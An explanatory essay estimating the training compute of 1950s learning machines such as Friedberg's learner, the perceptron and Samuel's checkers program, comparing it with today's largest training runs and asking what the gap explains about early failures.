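# Training compute in the 1950s and today, and what the gap says about early AI failures

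## Training compute, early learning machines, and what counts as a failure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to fit a learning system to its data or task. Some of the first learning systems date from the 1950s, when even large computers could do very little arithmetic by today's standards. Several of these systems learned badly or hardly at all. One of the two main explanations is that the machines were too small for methods that were basically sound. The other is that the methods lacked essential ideas or enough data to learn from, so a bigger machine would also have failed.

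An experiment from 1957 shows why it is hard to choose between these explanations. That summer Richard Friedberg, a medical student, used an IBM 704 computer in Poughkeepsie to test whether a machine could work out its own way of solving a problem, as The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported soon afterwards. Marvin Minsky described the procedure in his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. The learner ran the program on a small task, such as computing the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and putting the answer in a given place. After a success, it raised the chance that the same instructions would reappear in the same positions. The system did learn some extremely simple tasks, but it took around 1,000 times longer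 than it would have taken to try programs at random, without learning from earlier trials.

*Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper about speeding up Friedberg's technique, gave a figure of several hundred thousand errors before the first success on one of the simplest tasks. (If both figures refer to the same runs, blind guessing would have succeeded in some hundreds of tries.) A task made of two such tasks requires finding two working programs by chance at once, so the odds multiply. By the paper's estimate, it would take several hundred thousand times as long, or perhaps a million hours of computer time, which is more than a century.

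A modern machine would get through those million hours quickly, but slow hardware alone doesn't explain the poor result, because random search did better on the same hardware. That doesn't prove the method was wrong, though. The tasks were very easy, with little to learn, and the run doesn't show how the two would have compared on a harder task with far more trials.

### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a widely used database of AI models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. For older systems that worked in whole numbers, it counts integer operations instead. FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations performed per second, so it measures speed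 rather than total compute.

People often confuse the two, and a worked example from Epoch AI helps to separate them. OpenAI trained the large version of ImageGPT, a model of images, for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", meaning days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for memory and for one another, and the guide assumes 30 per cent. The estimate is then

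2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

One chip would have needed almost seven years for this and 2,500 chips would have needed one day, but the training compute is the same either way. The distinction between computing speed and training compute also matters for the 1950s. Multiplying a machine's speed by a stated time gives the compute available to an experimenter, but the experiment may have used far less.

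The other way to estimate training compute is to count operations from the system's design. Running one example through a network takes about two operations per connection, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so a common rule of thumb is six operations per adjustable connection per example. Epoch AI prefers counting where it can, since estimating from hardware usually requires guessing how much of the chips' capacity was used. For old research, counting is often the only option because nobody recorded the machine time.

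Neither route is precise. The guide's middle confidence grade allows for a tenfold error in either direction, and its lowest grade for a factor of about 31. These errors are large by the standards of most sciences, but they matter less when the quantities being compared differ by many orders of magnitude.

A method's compute requirement for a task is the training compute it would need to succeed at that task, if any amount would be enough. This requirement can't be determined by examining a machine. The dispute about the early failures is largely about compute requirements.

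### A perceptron corrects itself

This history involves two families of methods. The first is neural learning, whose best-known early example is the perceptron, designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt as a model of the brain. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a set of sensors that feeds a middle layer of "association units" through random, fixed connections. Each association unit adds up its inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. The units that fire send signals to a response unit, and learning changes only the strengths, or weights, of the connections to that response unit.

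The 1958 perceptron rules strengthened units that had been active. The rule people now associate with the perceptron appears in Rosenblatt's later book, *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962). It leaves the weights unchanged when the answer is right and, after an error, shifts the weights of the active units toward the right answer.

The book contains an example with two association units, small enough to do by hand. Pattern A activates both, and the response unit should answer "plus" (a weighted sum above the threshold of zero). Pattern B activates only the second, and the answer should be "minus" (a sum below zero). A sum of exactly zero is no answer and counts as an error. Both weights start at zero, and each correction adds or subtracts 1.

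| Step | Pattern | Inputs | Weights before | Weighted sum | Right answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | minus | 0, −1 |
| 2 | A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1 | plus | 1, 0 |
| 3 | B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | minus | 1, −1 |
| 4 | A | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | plus | 2, 0 |
| 5 | B | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | minus | 2, −1 |

In step 2, both inputs are on, so the sum is 1 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1. This is below the threshold and should be above it, so both weights go up by 1. The patterns share the second unit, so every correction for A undoes the previous correction for B, and only the first weight keeps rising. After five steps, pattern A gives 2 − 1 = 1 and pattern B gives −1, and no further errors occur.

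The training compute of this run is 27 operations, with four for each of the five weighted sums and seven for changes to the weights. The rule of thumb would have given 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 because it counts a backward pass through the network, which a perceptron does not make, but a difference of that size hardly matters here.

Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights sorts all the patterns correctly, and every pattern keeps coming back, this procedure will reach such a setting after a finite number of steps. The perceptron's design also simplifies what Minsky called credit assignment, which means deciding which parts of a system to credit or blame for a result. Because the perceptron has only one adjustable layer, the connections to correct are the active ones.

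Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described backpropagation in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*. The method computes how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to the error, so that training can adjust every layer. The units in the middle layers then come to represent useful features of the task, whereas a simple perceptron can use only the features its fixed wiring supplies.

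### Variation and selection

The second family, evolutionary search, improves programs or networks by making random changes and keeping the better results. Suppose the task is to find the string 111111, and the procedure learns nothing about a candidate except its score, the number of correct bits. It starts from 100100, which scores 2. One round then consists of making three copies, flipping one random bit in each, and scoring them:

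- 110100 scores 3
- 000100 scores 1
- 100110 scores 3

The procedure keeps one of the two copies that scored 3, say 110100, and uses it as the parent for the next round.

Flipping one random bit at a time and keeping only the improvements is hardly worth doing for six bits, since there are only 64 strings to guess from. For 64 bits, this method would take about 300 tries on average, even starting with every bit wrong, while blind guessing would take about 1.8 × 10^19.

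But the advantage depends entirely on how the score is given. If the procedure receives a point only when the whole string is right, nearly every copy scores zero, as its parent did, and selection can't tell which copies are closer. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. Small changes usually make no difference to the score, so a search that takes small steps has nothing to guide it. Friedberg's learner also worked by random alteration and selection, and received only a verdict of success or failure on each program. By Minsky's account, Friedberg and his colleagues put the poor result down partly to changing one instruction at a time. Minsky added credit assignment as a further cause, because a working program succeeds through groups of instructions acting together, while the learner rewarded instructions singly.

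### Five meanings of "failure"

People who argue about the early work tend to conflate at least five things: an experiment that missed its goal, a method that lost to a baseline on equal compute, a proof that a method cannot do a task, a research programme that stalled, and a forecast that did not come true. More compute would have changed some of these more than others, and some not at all.

Whether an experiment failed depends on what it was meant to achieve. The Harvard Crimson presented Friedberg's tests as evidence that computers may be able to learn from experience. *Some experiments in machine learning* judged the same technique to be far from a feasible way to program a computer. I don't think these conflict, because they apply different standards. Rosenblatt similarly complained that his critics mistook a brain model for a pattern-recognition device. Even when an experiment did miss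 its goal, the miss alone doesn't show whether success required slightly more compute than the experiment used, more than any computer could ever provide, or whether no amount would have been enough.

A baseline removes machine size from the comparison because both methods do the same amount of work, but the choice of baseline matters. In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared an improved version of the learner with versions that lacked the scoring mechanism, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky compared the improved learner with pure chance, found it still slightly worse, and rejected their conclusion. He argued that the improvements had merely made the search more random, and so closer to guessing. Scoring can help a particular machine even if that machine still does worse than guessing. Judging whether the learning was worth the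 computation requires Minsky's baseline.

A proof that a machine cannot learn a task holds regardless of how much compute goes into training it. Rosenblatt pointed out that a machine with its sensors wired straight to the response unit cannot learn every classification. Suppose it must answer "plus" when either of two sensors is active alone and "minus" when both are active. To get the first two cases right, both weights must be above zero. Their sum is then also above zero, so the machine wrongly answers "plus" when both sensors are active, however long anyone trains it.

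A middle layer removes this obstacle, but a proof that a machine *can* do something may be just as remote from practice. Rosenblatt also showed that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible pattern can learn any classification, though he called the construction uneconomical. His own machine had 400 light sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. If each sensor is either on or off, there are 2^400 possible patterns, so the construction would need about 10^120 units.

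A research programme stalls when it loses people or money, and even whether that happened can be disputed. IEEE Spectrum gives the usual account, in which government funding dried up and the first "AI winter" came in the 1970s. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* disputes this, citing membership of the main American special-interest group for AI, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. The column allows that a few prominent laboratories may have suffered. I would not use either account to judge neural or evolutionary methods, because the founders of the leading American laboratories favoured symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by coded rules of logic.

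Forecasts are the easiest failures to quote. According to Communications of the ACM, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable of every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Such a forecast can be wrong about the date even if it is right about what is possible. A bad forecast also does not discredit the forecaster's other work. Minsky's diagnosis of Friedberg's program has to be judged by what happened inside that program.

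## What the experiments of the 1950s computed

Friedberg's program was one of about a dozen learning experiments from 1950 to 1960 that left enough of a record to examine. Some ran on general-purpose computers such as the IBM 704. Others used single-purpose machines made of relays, motors and knobs. These machines did no arithmetic in the usual sense, so their training compute has to mean the number of operations a computer would need for the same job.

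### Relays, motors and knobs

The smallest of these machines was Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built at Bell Laboratories in 1950. It had to find a target in a maze of 25 squares whose walls Shannon could rearrange. The mouse was essentially a magnet on wheels, and the learning took place under the floor in telephone relays, which are switches that stay in one of two positions. In each square, the relays steered the mouse in one direction after another until it got through, then stored the direction in which it had left. If the mouse came back to a square, its next exit replaced the stored one. By the time it reached the target, the stored directions formed a path from the start without any loops, which the mouse followed on its second run.

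Two relays can hold one of four directions, so the learned maze of 25 squares took up 50 bits. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 40 FLOP, which would be about right for storing one direction per square and replacing some of them later. Theseus learned one particular maze and had to explore again after Shannon moved the walls.

Marvin Minsky's first learning machine, SNARC, which he built with Dean Edmonds at Harvard in 1951, also worked on a maze. It had 40 artificial neurons, each with a knob whose position set how likely an incoming signal was to get through. When a simulated rat made a good move, the operator gave a reward, and a motor turned the knobs of the neurons that had just been active. This strengthened every recently active neuron, whether or not it had contributed to the move, which is a very simple form of the credit assignment problem. Epoch AI lists SNARC without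 an estimate of its training compute. Any estimate would depend on how many moves the rat made during training.

Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron was much larger. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units, and each adjustable weight was a variable resistor turned by a motor. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.9 × 10^5 operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per adjustable connection per example, training one response unit, which has 512 adjustable connections, takes about 3,000 operations per pattern. The estimate therefore covers a short training session of about 225 patterns for one response unit, or only 28 if all eight were learning at once.

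It is also unclear which session the figure describes. Epoch AI dates the Mark I to January 1957, the month of Rosenblatt's first report on the perceptron, but his team finished the machine later. The estimate is best read as the compute used in a typical small perceptron experiment of the period.

ADALINE, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff built at Stanford in 1960, was simpler than the Mark I but had a better learning rule. The operator set a pattern by hand on a four-by-four panel of switches. The machine had one weight for each switch and a seventeenth that acted as an adjustable threshold. Its answer was the sign of the weighted sum. A perceptron changes its weights only after a wrong answer, but ADALINE compared the sum with a target of +1 or −1, so it also learned from answers that were right by a narrow margin. If the target is +1 and the sum is 0.2, for example, the answer is correct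 but the error is 0.8. Moving each of the 17 weights by 0.8 ÷ 17, or about 0.047, in the direction that raises the sum brings it to 1.

By the rule of thumb, training on one pattern takes 6 × 17 = 102 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training ADALINE took 6.6 × 10^3 operations, which corresponds to about 65 patterns, a plausible number for someone to enter by flipping switches.

### Networks inside a computer

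A network simulated on a general-purpose computer is easier to change than one made of wire, but the computer has to work through the connections one after another. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran some of the first such simulations at MIT in 1954. Their computer's memory limited them to 128 artificial neurons. They trained networks to tell simple patterns apart and found that a trained network still worked after they removed up to a tenth of its neurons at random. Epoch AI lists what appears to be this work as "Self Organizing System", from MIT and dated March 1955, but gives no estimate of its training compute.

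At IBM, Nathaniel Rochester and his colleagues used simulation to test a theory of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. He expected this to produce "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that keep one another active and could therefore represent a thing or an idea. In the IBM team's first simulation, no assemblies formed. Hebb's colleague Peter Milner then revised the theory by adding inhibitory connections, through which one neuron makes another less likely to fire. The team reported in 1956 that assemblies formed with Milner's changes but did not yet behave as the theory required.

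The team changed the theory for the revised simulation, but they also used more neurons and ran it on the faster IBM 704, so the result does not show that the new idea alone made the difference. The simulations had no score to improve. The team wanted to see whether a structure would appear, which makes "training compute" a slightly awkward term for the computation they used. The simulations do not appear in Epoch AI's list.

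Rosenblatt also simulated perceptrons on the 704 and published a set of results in March 1960. The perceptrons had to sort simple shapes and letters. Rosenblatt explained in an article on the project that a machine could recognise a square by comparing it with a library of stored images if squares always appeared in the same place, at the same angle and at the same size. It was harder to recognise a square that had moved, turned or shrunk. A perceptron had no built-in way to undo such changes, so it had to learn from examples in many positions.

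Epoch AI estimates that these simulations took 7.2 × 10^8 operations, about a thousand times its figure for the Mark I. More examples may explain part of the difference. The wiring may explain part too, because the 704 had to calculate what every association unit received, while the Mark I's fixed wires carried the signals from the sensors.

Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, which he described in 1959, had a similar layered structure but began from features that people had chosen. The lowest parts, which Selfridge called "demons", measured simple properties of the input. Each demon in the next layer stood for one possible answer and added up the measurements using its own weights, and a final demon picked the answer with the largest total. Selfridge and his colleagues at MIT applied the scheme to telling dots from dashes in hand-sent Morse code, where a slow operator's dot can last as long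 as a fast operator's dash. The program adjusted its weights by hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that improve the result.

Selfridge also proposed discarding the least useful feature detectors and replacing them with altered or combined versions of the better ones. This amounts to evolutionary search, so the two families of methods already overlapped somewhat. Epoch AI's estimate for the Morse program is 6.0 × 10^8.

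### Learning at every move of a checkers game

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, was the one that succeeded among these experiments. It ran on an IBM 704, like Friedberg's. Samuel gave it the rules and a method of looking ahead, and it played a fairly interesting game before it had learned anything.

A complete search of checkers would involve some 10^40 choices of move, according to Minsky. Samuel's program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which 16 were in use at any time, and the program learned the weights.

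The difficult part was deciding when a weight was wrong. A game of checkers has dozens of moves and only one result, so a win gives almost no information about which moves were good. Samuel instead used look-ahead to correct the weights. Suppose the program scores the present position at 2 and then considers two moves. After the first, the opponent's possible replies lead to positions scored 6 and 1, and after the second, to positions scored 5 and 4. A sensible opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, so the first move is worth 1 and the second 4. The program would choose the second move, so look-ahead gives the present position a score of 4 instead of 2. The program then adjusts its weights so that the direct score of such a position is higher next time.

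This gave the program something to learn from at every move. Minsky noted this advantage in his 1961 survey and quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone held enough information for a program to learn anything in a realistic time. Samuel's program played better than Samuel himself after eight to ten hours of machine time.

### From machine time to operations

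Epoch AI gives 4.3 × 10^8 operations for Samuel's program, and this estimate is easy to reproduce. IBM rated the 704 at about 12,000 floating-point additions per second. Ten hours at that speed is

10 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 12,000 FLOP/s = 4.32 × 10^8 FLOP.

The match is so close that Epoch AI presumably did the same calculation. If so, its figure is based on running time, not on a count of the program's operations. The program spent most of those ten hours generating moves and looking ahead, which involves little floating-point arithmetic. The 704 could also carry out roughly 40,000 simple instructions per second, and at that rate, ten hours would give 1.4 × 10^9 instructions.

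The calculations above for ADALINE and the Mark I used the other method, which counts operations from the design, but worked backwards from the total to the number of examples. Each example counts again every time the training repeats it. Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, so an addition of two small whole numbers in 1959 counts as much as a floating-point addition on a modern chip.

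The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for the period. The last column shows how long a 704 would have needed for the same number of operations, at 12,000 per second.

| System | Year in Epoch AI's list | Training compute (operations) | Equivalent time on an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | 40 | 0.003 seconds |
| SNARC | 1952 | no estimate | |
| Genetic algorithm, Institute for Advanced Study | 1954 | no estimate | |
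| Self-organising system, MIT | 1955 | no estimate | |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | 6.9 × 10^5 | 1 minute |
| Pandemonium (Morse code) | 1959 | 6.0 × 10^8 | 14 hours |
| Samuel's checkers program | 1959 | 4.3 × 10^8 | 10 hours |
| Perceptron (1960 simulations) | 1960 | 7.2 × 10^8 | 17 hours |
| ADALINE | 1960 | 6.6 × 10^3 | 0.6 seconds |

All six estimates together come to less than two days of work for one computer.

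Epoch AI's best confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of 3 in either direction, and the two lower grades allow for factors of 10 and about 31. Each range is meant to hold with 90 per cent confidence. The three largest estimates in the table are within a factor of two of one another, so even if all three had the best grade, we could not tell which experiment used the most compute. The estimates for ADALINE and the 1960 perceptron simulations differ by a factor of about 100,000, which is far more than the error any grade allows for.

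The bands cover possible errors in inputs such as the number of examples or hours, but not the choice of what to count, which could matter just as much for Theseus or Samuel's program.

The early record is also thin. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the study for which Epoch AI's dataset was first put together, fitted its 1952–2010 trend to only 19 systems. These systems are not a random sample. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, drew more than 1,000 citations, saw significant use or has historical importance, and a failed experiment is unlikely to meet any of these criteria. Friedberg's learner, the decade's best-known failure, is missing from the list, so a figure for its compute has to come from another source.

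### Numbers that reproduce

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested an evolutionary approach in which one might build a simple "child machine" and improve it by mutation, with a human experimenter judging the results. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), a history of evolution on computers, notes that he tried something of the kind himself. Turing taught his machine a few things, but wrote that the teaching method was "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful". He published no details, so we can't count the computation he used.

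Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, ran the first substantial experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The historian George Dyson, in *Barricelli's Universe*, dates their start to 10:38 p.m. on March 3, 1953, when Barricelli filled the computer's memory, which held about five kilobytes, with random numbers he had drawn from a shuffled pack of cards.

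Barricelli's "universe", as the media scholar Alexander Galloway describes it, was a row of 512 cells, each of which could hold a whole number from −18 to 18. These numbers were the genes. Fixed rules, which Barricelli called norms, turned each row into the next generation. In the basic scheme, a number's value determined where its copy went, so a 3 was copied three cells to the right and a −2 two cells to the left. Other rules determined what happened when two different numbers were copied into the same cell, and these collisions could produce a mutation. Barricelli called a group of numbers an organism if it kept reappearing generation after generation.

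Barricelli was testing an idea about the origin of life. In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), the English translation of his 1954 paper, he argues that reproduction, mutation and survival of the fittest are not enough to start an evolutionary process like the biological one. He proposed that symbiosis, in which separate genes come to depend on one another, is also necessary. So he chose rules under which a number could not do well alone.

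The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the results remarkable. In a passage on the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli* page, he says the runs produced new species, parasites and predators that nobody had programmed in. He also describes long periods in which one dominant species hardly changed and then suddenly gave way to another. These are interpretations of patterns in rows of numbers, which a sceptic could describe in plainer words. The experiment was not a failed attempt at machine learning, because it had no task and no score. Taylor and colleagues report that most researchers from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s used evolution as a practical tool for optimisation and left Barricelli's larger aim aside.

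Barricelli's compute can be bounded only roughly, since the total number of generations is uncertain. The Princeton computer took about 62 millionths of a second for an addition, so it could do some 16,000 operations per second, or about 4.6 × 10^8 in an eight-hour night. If updating a cell took 50 operations, which is a guess, one generation would take about 26,000 operations and a night would allow some 18,000 generations. Barricelli certainly produced more generations than he could look at. According to a caption in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils Barricelli "blueprint"*, he transferred only five generations in every hundred to punched cards.

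He could have run at most 1.3 × 10^11 operations, even with the computer to himself day and night from March to the end of May. He shared it with other users, including meteorologists, so the real figure must be far lower. A few nights of work, or 10^9 to 10^10 operations, seems a reasonable guess.

### Friedberg's learner on the 704

The Harvard Crimson named the three parts of Friedberg's experiment, all simulated on the 704. "Herman" was the very simple computer that ran the 64-instruction programs. The "Teacher" checked whether Herman had put the right answer in the right place, and the "Learner" changed the program. According to the newspaper, the question was whether the machine would have to try an astronomical number of methods or could use some judgment in choosing among them.

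The credit scheme treated each place in the program separately and favoured the instruction that had most often been part of a successful program. Friedberg reports limited success for the scheme in the abstract of his 1958 paper.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program has three places, each holding instruction X or Y. The program works if it contains no Y or exactly two, and fails otherwise. The learner happens to try YYX, YXY and XYY, which all work. In each place, Y has now appeared in two successes and X in one, so the learner settles on YYY, which fails. Half of the eight possible programs work, so a random guess would have had an even chance of working. The learner credited each instruction accurately, but this credit did not show which instructions worked together.

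To improve on this, Friedberg, Dunham and North changed how the machine generated programs and how it assigned credit. They also "primed" it by starting it with some instructions known to be useful. The learner still did slightly worse than chance. Dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty helped more clearly, as Friedberg and colleagues noted. Minsky called this a real success, but observed that it did not use the credit scheme.

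Friedberg seems to have recognized that his first results were limited. He told The Harvard Crimson that the machine had solved its problems but that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He compared his progress to that of the first man to notice that paper sticks to a comb, an early step toward the invention of radio.

*Some experiments in machine learning* gave a figure of a million hours for a task made of two simple ones, which allows a rough estimate of the computing that one simple task took. The paper multiplied the time for one simple task by several hundred thousand, the number of failed tries before the first success. Dividing the million hours by 200,000 gives five hours for one simple task, and dividing by 500,000 gives two. At 12,000 operations per second, this is between 9 × 10^7 and 2 × 10^8 operations. Counting simple instructions at 40,000 per second, which suits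 a program that did no floating-point arithmetic, raises the upper end to about 7 × 10^8.

The time per try gives a check on this estimate. If 300,000 tries took a little over three hours, each took about 0.04 seconds, or 1,600 instructions on the 704. If a 64-instruction program ran once from beginning to end, the 704 would have executed 25 instructions for each simulated one. That is a plausible ratio for simulating one computer on another, so the estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten. It covers only the first success on one task, and the whole series of experiments must have used more compute.

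If Minsky's factor of 1,000 applies to the same task, blind guessing would have needed about 12 seconds of machine time, compared with more than three hours for the learner.

Friedberg's learner thus used about as much compute as Samuel's program, on the same model of computer. Samuel's program ended up playing better checkers than he did, while Friedberg's learned how to combine two bits. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Samuel had supplied the rules, the look-ahead and a list of sensible features, and Friedberg deliberately supplied almost nothing. Still, the size of the machine can't explain the difference in results, because it was the same in both experiments.

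### What the computers could have done

All the figures so far are for used compute. The available compute of an IBM 704, working without a break for one year, is

12,000 FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^11 FLOP,

or roughly 4 × 10^11. The largest estimate in the table, for the 1960 perceptron simulations, is about one five-hundredth of that.

Nobody could have used the full amount. About half the operations in a neural network are multiplications, and the 704 took more than twice as long to multiply as to add, which alone would lower the maximum to around 2 × 10^11 operations. Breakdowns and other users would have lowered it further. Memory was a separate limit. Farley and Clark could not have simulated a thousand neurons by running their computer for longer, because it didn't have enough memory to store them.

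Even so, most of these researchers stopped well short of what their machines allowed. Some had their answer after a few hours. Others could see that a longer run would be hopeless, as with Friedberg's double task, which would have taken a million hours. The compute used in an experiment therefore depends on what the experimenter wanted to find out as well as on what the hardware could do. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that the backpropagation experiments of October 1986 used 6.7 × 10^8 operations, slightly fewer than Rosenblatt's simulations of 1960, although computers had become far faster by then.

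## How large the gap to today's training runs is

The modern figures are also uncertain, because the companies that train the largest AI models seldom publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 7 × 10^17 times its estimate for Rosenblatt's perceptron simulations of 1960.

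### The largest runs

Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figures largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. It estimates that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 28,000 years of work for a single chip. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the most that xAI could have got out of those hours is

246 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

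A total of 5 × 10^26 implies that the chips ran at 57 per cent of their peak speed, which is high for a real training run. At the 30 per cent assumed in the ImageGPT estimate, the same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^26. But xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip handles about twice as fast. The published figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

Figures like this also change after publication. Epoch AI listed Grok 3, xAI's previous model, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labelled the estimate "high-precision", but has since lowered it to 3.5 × 10^26.

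For many models, developers release too little information to calculate training compute even from the hardware used. Epoch AI then estimates it from test scores. Using models with known training compute, it fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then reads off the compute that would explain the new model's scores. When tested on models whose compute was already known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering and include most of the leading models of 2026.

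Some of those models have probably overtaken Grok 4. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and told reporters that the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A New York Times article from October, published in Italian as Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), gives an estimate of nearly 10^27 operations for the run.

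The number of chips makes that figure plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the hardware as the company's Grace Blackwell generation. The assumptions in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* imply about 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip of this kind. At 30 per cent of that speed, 100,000 chips would perform 10^27 operations in about ten weeks and 1.4 × 10^27 in 100 days. The largest run to date may therefore be two or three times the size of Grok 4's, but nobody outside the companies can say which run it was.

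Estimates for older models vary by similar amounts. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the New York Times article gives 5 × 10^21 operations, while Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10^21.

### Fifteen orders of magnitude, or twenty-five

The compute gap is the training compute of a large modern run divided by that of an early experiment. The table divides Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 by several early figures. Using GPT-6 Astra instead would roughly double every ratio, adding only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

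| Early reference point | Operations | Grok 4 divided by this | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 40 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 25 |
| ADALINE | 6.6 × 10^3 | 7.6 × 10^22 | 23 |
| Perceptron Mark I | 6.9 × 10^5 | 7.2 × 10^20 | 21 |
| Friedberg's learner, one simple task | 9 × 10^7 to 7 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 | 18 to 19 |
| Samuel's checkers program | 4.3 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 18 |
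| Perceptron simulations, 1960 | 7.2 × 10^8 | 6.9 × 10^17 | 18 |
| IBM 704 running for a year | 3.8 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 15 |

These figures are all fair measures of the gap, but they suit different purposes. The figure of 25 orders of magnitude measures how far machine learning has come since Shannon's mouse, Theseus. It doesn't help explain why early methods failed, because Theseus learned its maze with the compute it had.

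The gap of 21 orders of magnitude between the Mark I and today's training runs is based on a short session with a small perceptron. It fairly represents how much less training a typical early network received than a modern one, but it would be misleading as a measure of what perceptrons had a chance to show in that period, because Rosenblatt's own simulations used a thousand times more compute.

The compute an experiment actually used is the relevant figure for judging a method by its results. The larger experiments of the 1950s used about 18 orders of magnitude less compute than today's training runs. Among them, the gap is about the same for Friedberg's learner, the decade's best-known failure, as for Samuel's program, its clearest success.

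The last row shows available compute, which helps show whether the researchers could have got much further by persisting. A full year on a 704 would have closed a little under three of the 18 orders of magnitude between the 1960 simulations and today's training runs. Running one machine for a working lifetime would not have closed the other 15.

That row compares the compute one modern developer used with the compute an early one could have used. To compare available compute on both sides, a modern figure comes from Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, which puts the largest data centre's capacity at the end of 2025 at more than 20 such runs every month. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a year of these runs comes to at least 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 16 orders of magnitude above a year on a 704. The figure dates quickly, since the record for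 computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The choice of starting point thus changes the ratio by ten orders of magnitude, much more than errors in the estimates would. Even if an early figure had Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade and the Grok 4 figure were off by a factor of three in the direction that compounds the error, the ratio would change by about two orders of magnitude.

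### Slow growth, then fast

Most of the gap is recent. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain, with a 95 per cent range of 17 to 29 months. It roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of 4× to 6×. That is a doubling about every five months.

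Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a trend to the record-setting systems alone, and it reaches about 3 × 10^14 FLOP by 2009. Training compute grew by less than six orders of magnitude in the half century between the perceptron simulations of 1960 and that point, then by another twelve in the sixteen years to Grok 4.

The first of those periods was also uneven, since the backpropagation experiments of 1986 used no more compute than Rosenblatt's simulations of 1960.

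Estimates of how fast training compute has grown depend heavily on which systems are sampled. A 2018 OpenAI analysis found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A later writer added seven newer models and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses mixed two groups of systems. In late 2015, a few companies began training models with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual. An analysis that starts with ordinary systems and ends with these larger ones will find very rapid growth, while one that starts with the larger ones will find little. The team treats the two groups separately, but says it isn't confident in the distinction.

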